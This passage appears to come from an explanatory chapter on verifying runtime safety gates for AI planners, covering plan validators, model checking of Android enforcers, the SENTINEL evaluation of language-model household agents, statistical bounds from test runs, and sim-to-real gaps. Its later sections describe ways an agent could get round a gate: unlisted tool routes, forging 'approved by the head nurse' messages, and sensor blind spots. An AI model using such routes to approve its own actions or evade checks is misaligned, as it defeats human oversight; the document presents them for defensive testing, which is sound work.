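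Simulating a plan is much easier than finding one. *PDDL2.1* (2011) notes that a plan is finite, so when a problem contains only true-or-false facts, a validator only has to step through it. Quantities that change continuously are harder to check. One of Howey and colleagues' examples requires t⁴ − 3t + 1 to stay above zero between t = 0 and t = 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1, so a validator that checked only the two ends would miss the violation. The validator VAL instead finds the points where the expression crosses zero. The researchers needed this for the Beagle 2 space mission, where solar panels charged a battery while instruments drained it, and the charge could dip below its minimum in the middle of an activity. Computers also store such numbers with limited precision, so validators check them only to within a tolerance, and a verdict is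 less reliable when a plan barely meets a limit.

### Bugs in the validator

Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, give the usual reason for trusting a validator more than a planner. A validator should be a simple program, so it is easier to inspect and less likely to contain mistakes.

Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that the plan validator VAL could confuse two different facts. If an action required a relation P between objects named OA and OB, VAL accepted a state in which P held between O and AOB, because both pairs of names spell OAOB when run together. The researchers used this bug to build incorrect plans that VAL accepted as valid. VAL also crashed on 111 competition problems and sometimes rejected valid plans. The false acceptances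 never appeared in the competition problems, so they could have gone unnoticed through years of routine use.

Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a replacement for VAL in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They first defined a valid plan in about 50 lines of logic, compared with 224 lines of code in VAL. They then proved that their optimized program accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan meets that definition. The program ran about as fast as VAL. The proof does not cover the code that parses the input files or displays the result, and people still have to judge whether the 50 lines express what they mean by a valid plan.

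Abdulaziz and Koller extended this approach to actions that take time. In their example, an elevator's door must stay closed for the whole ride. Facts change only when an action starts or ends, so the validator checks that the door is closed once between each such moment and the next. It also rejects plans in which two actions interfere at the same instant, for example when one makes a fact true and the other makes it false.

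### Checking the layer for every plan

A validator has to run again for each new plan. To show that a layer works for all plans, a designer can use a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. For Rule B, the model would contain the gate, the corridor and a stand-in planner that can propose any action at any time. If no sequence of proposals leads to a violation, the gate enforces the rule for every planner, including one that an attacker controls. Otherwise, the model checker returns a sequence that breaks the rule. State explosion limits this method, as it limits shields.

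The model also has to include the system that the layer guards, because a layer can enforce its own rule and still cause harm. Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, studied small programs that make Android apps release phone resources properly. Two of them supervise the media player:

- The first enforces the rule that an app must release the player before its screen closes. If the app forgets, the enforcer inserts the "release" call.
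- The second enforces the rule that an app must stop a player it has started. If the app forgets, the enforcer inserts the "stop" call.

Each enforcer works correctly alone. If an app omits both the "stop" and "release" calls, both enforcers act when the screen closes, in no fixed order. Calling "stop" before "release" works. If "release" comes first, the other enforcer tries to stop a player that no longer exists, and the app crashes.

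Riganelli and colleagues look for conflicts between enforcers before anyone installs them. They turn each edit automaton into a state machine, combine the machines, and add models of an app's life cycle and of the calls that each resource accepts. The UPPAAL model checker then tests whether the combination can break a policy or reach a state from which it cannot continue. Because every Android app follows the same life cycle, one analysis covers all apps.

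An analysis of 25 policies for ten resources found conflicts in five of the resources, including the camera and the media recorder. When the conflicting enforcers ran on a real device with an app that misused the resource, the app crashed every time. The analysis also identified enforcers that can safely run together, such as two of the four for the camera.

Giving one enforcer priority does not always help, because one enforcer's action can change what another depends on. Suppose one gate locks the courier robot's medicine compartment at the end of a shift and another switches the robot off. If the robot is switched off first, the lock never closes. Gates that only refuse actions avoid this problem, although their rules can still leave the robot with no permitted action.

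A model check covers the model of the layer, but the running program may differ from that model. Kekatos and colleagues addressed this for their temporal rules through comparison with an independent engine. Another option is to generate tests from the enforcer's model, as *Test4Enforcers* (Guzman, Riganelli and colleagues, 2020) does for Android. *Non-Functional Testing of Runtime Enforcers in Android* (2022) describes running the same sequence of events twice, once with the enforcer and once without it, and comparing the results. The results must match if the sequence is compliant, which tests transparency, and must differ if it breaks the policy. A difference proves that the enforcer intervened, but someone still has to check that the new result complies.

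### SENTINEL: meaning, plan and trajectory

Model checking a household robot with a language model as its planner is rarely practical. The home has too many possible states, and nobody has a usable model of what the language model will output. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, therefore run such agents many times in simulators and check the recorded behaviour against formal rules. (The office-agent framework called Sentinel is a different system.) They check at three levels:

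1. **Meaning.** The agent translates safety rules from English into LTL. A program tests whether each formula is logically equivalent to one written by experts, so a differently worded formula with the same meaning counts as correct.
2. **Plan.** The agent writes a high-level plan, and the checker tests it against the experts' formulas before anything moves.
3. **Trajectory.** The agent turns its plan into detailed actions, which the simulator executes. The checker merges several runs of the same task into a tree whose branches separate where the runs differ. It then tests the tree with computation tree logic (CTL), which adds "on every branch" and "on some branch" to the operators of LTL.

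The rules cover hazards such as liquid next to electronics or an oven left on. The first two levels used 91 long tasks in the household simulator VirtualHome, with five plans per task. The third level used 211 tasks in AI2-THOR, another household simulator, with five runs per task.

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe and successful plans | Safe runs | Safe and successful runs |
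|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 87.7% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 84.6% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 76.3% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 88.8% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

Every model did much worse in execution than in planning. Zhan and colleagues attribute this mainly to details the plan leaves out, such as the exact coordinates where the robot puts something down, and to movement controllers with no safety checks. For example, a plan to put a phone on a counter can be safe, but the agent may then choose a spot beside a full sink. However, the planning and execution tests used different simulators and tasks, so the size of the drop does not measure the effect of execution alone.

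The levels also rank the models differently. DeepSeek V3.1 had the safest plans but only the third-safest runs, so testing plans alone would not have identified the model with the safest runs. Conditional prohibitions, such as "if the stove is on, paper must not be nearby", caused more translation errors than unconditional ones. GPT-5, an earlier model, matched the experts on 99.3% of rules about order but only 36.7% of rules about forbidden states.

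Agents that saw camera images tended to be safer. With images, 55.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs were safe, compared with 30.7% with text alone. But the version with images also chose each action after seeing the result of the last one, while the text version carried out a fixed sequence, so the images may not explain the whole difference.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 could revise its actions up to three times after feedback on its mistakes. Feedback from the formal checker raised the share of safe and successful runs by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 8.5 points for feedback from a second copy of the model acting as a judge. The judge correctly identified 95% of the safe runs as safe, but in nearly 83% of the unsafe runs it either found no problem or identified the wrong one.

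Zhan and colleagues state that their method detects violations but gives no formal guarantee. The tree contains only branches that the agent took. If an agent leaves the oven on in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that the mistake won't appear in any of five runs.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose the courier completes n test runs without a violation. Let p be the true probability that a run contains one. If the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

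(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a hospital records 300 runs without a violation, it can be fairly confident that the violation rate is below 1%, because a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean runs, which would take 600 days at 50 deliveries a day.

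A single violation in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If the developers then fix the fault, the count of clean runs restarts from zero because the system has changed. Otherwise, they could keep fixing faults and report only the clean runs in between.

A violation count includes only the violations that were detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting a report that it found none. If the hospital's checks catch only half of all violations, 300 runs with no detected violations support an upper bound of 2% on the violation rate, not 1%. If the door sensor covers only the main entrance to the sterile room, no number of runs will reveal a contaminated robot at the service hatch.

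The bound also applies only to the conditions under which the tests were run. Suppose a fire alarm sounds in one run out of a thousand and the courier always breaks a rule when it does. There is a 74% chance that 300 runs include no alarm, so the test will probably show no violations. The 1% bound is still correct for this hospital, where the true rate is 0.1%, but it would be far too low in a building where alarms sound every day. An attacker creates the same problem by choosing the requests most likely to cause a violation. Zhan and colleagues add that the behavior of language-model agents can change with the prompt, the settings and the provider's version of the model, so even runs from the same hospital may not come from one fixed process.

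### Looking for rare violations

Testing each rare condition separately requires far fewer runs. Alarms occur in one run out of a thousand, so waiting for 300 of them to occur naturally would take about 300,000 runs. The hospital can instead trigger an alarm in each of 300 simulated deliveries. If none of these deliveries violates the policy, the violation rate during alarms is probably below 1%, and alarms would then add less than one violation per 100,000 runs to the overall rate. This result depends on a good estimate of how often alarms occur, and runs without alarms still need their own tests.

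A search program can also look for violations, using the STL score as a guide. Suppose one person in the corridor delays the robot and leaves it with a battery margin of three units. The program tries adding a second person or having the first stay longer, and keeps whichever change lowers the margin most. It continues until the score becomes negative or time runs out. Any violation it finds gives the developers a specific failure to fix. But because the program deliberately chooses difficult scenarios, 300 searches that find no violation do not support a bound of 1%. A search can also miss a violation that lies far from the scenarios it tried.

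Generated scenarios help to cover combinations that a test author might overlook. For SENTINEL, Zhan and colleagues wrote templates that specify a type of hazard, the objects it needs and the actions that could trigger it. A program filled in the templates with objects from each scene and placed hazards along the robot's path or at its destination. The resulting tasks included 75 of the simulator's 115 kinds of object. The researchers do not claim to have covered every hazard, and the templates can generate only hazards that their writers thought of.

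### Routes around the layer

Evidence for the third claim starts with a list of everything that can produce an effect. For the courier, the list includes the planner's tools, the technician's app, the manual joystick and any script that sends commands to the motors. An office agent may be able to send the same file through an e-mail tool, a shared folder or a general command line.

Somebody then has to attempt a forbidden action by each route and confirm that the gate blocks it. When Kekatos and colleagues audited their own gate, they found tools that bypassed one of its checks. Such tests cover only the routes on the list, so the hospital should also make any other route unusable. If only the gate holds the key that the motors require, a forgotten script cannot move the robot. The same test should run automatically whenever somebody adds a tool, because the tool may create a route that is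 not on the list.

A gate can apply its rules correctly and still allow an unapproved action if it relies on a false approval. If it accepts any message that says "approved by the head nurse", an agent that can write messages can approve its own actions. A trustworthy approval comes through a channel the agent cannot write to, identifies the person who gave it and the exact action it covers, and expires. The hospital can test this by submitting a forged approval, an expired one and one issued for a different patient, all of which the gate must refuse. It should also submit a valid approval, since a gate that refused every approval would pass the other three tests.

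### Changes and records

A proof or test result applies to one version of the rules, the tools and the model. When any of these changes, the hospital needs regression tests, which repeat old cases to check that nothing has broken. For Rule B, a good case is the trace with two ward visits that distinguished the correct formula from the faulty one. The tests should also include every past failure, along with compliant traces that the gate must let through unchanged.

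The hospital can also run last month's recorded actions through both the old and the new rules and list the verdicts that differ. If a change to the battery rule alters a verdict about medicine, someone has made a mistake. This comparison does not show how the planner will react to new refusals. If a new rule inserts or replaces actions, the hospital should also recheck the whole combination of rules, because Riganelli and colleagues found conflicts between enforcers that each worked on their own.

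These comparisons depend on a detailed log. Each entry should contain the proposed action, the facts the gate used, the rule version, the verdict and what happened next. An auditor can then recompute the verdict and find out whether a violation came from a wrong rule, a wrong fact or a fault in the program. The planner must not be able to edit the log.

A gate's log cannot include actions that bypassed the gate, so the auditor also needs independent records. If the log contains 40 handovers but the pharmacy's stock has fallen by 41 packages, the hospital can investigate whether one package left by another route or somebody miscounted.

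### From the simulator to the hospital

The hospital can run 30,000 deliveries in a simulator overnight, but the resulting bound of 1 in 10,000 applies only to the simulator. If the simulated battery uses no power while the robot waits, extra runs will repeat the error. Simulators also leave some things out. Zhan and colleagues excluded rules with time limits, such as turning an oven off within ten minutes, because the household simulators do not keep time accurately enough.

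One test compared the simulator with a real robot arm, which had to heat vegetables in a microwave that already contained an aluminium can. The unsafe plan started the microwave with the can inside, and the safe plan removed it first. Each plan received the same verdict in the simulator as on the real arm. Zhan and colleagues attribute this agreement to describing both settings with the same predicates, such as "metal is in the microwave". It is not evidence that the simulator reproduces the arm's movements or that a camera would notice the can.

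The remedy is to measure the real system. For the courier, this means recording its power use as it moves, waits and carries a load, in warm and cold corridors, and correcting the model where it differs from the measurements. It also means having nurses and infection-control staff watch real deliveries, which can reveal errors in the predicates, such as "disinfect" becoming true before the cleaning cycle ends.

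Some differences between the model and the real system will appear only after deployment. A run-time monitor can catch some of them by comparing each prediction with the next measurement. With the faulty model in which waiting uses no power, the gauge would read four units after the first wait at the ward instead of the predicted five, and the monitor would detect the difference. If it treated this as a fault and sent the robot home at once, the robot would arrive just as the battery ran out.

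The monitor can also compare conditions in use with conditions in testing. If an alarm sounded in one test run out of a thousand but now sounds in one delivery out of fifty, the old bound no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

A monitor cannot detect what its sensors do not measure. If the battery gauge sticks at five, the prediction and the reading will agree until the courier robot stops. A second measurement, such as the battery's voltage, could reveal the fault. If a patient touches the robot and no sensor registers the contact, the robot will enter the sterile room contaminated, and both the monitor and the log will record a compliant delivery.
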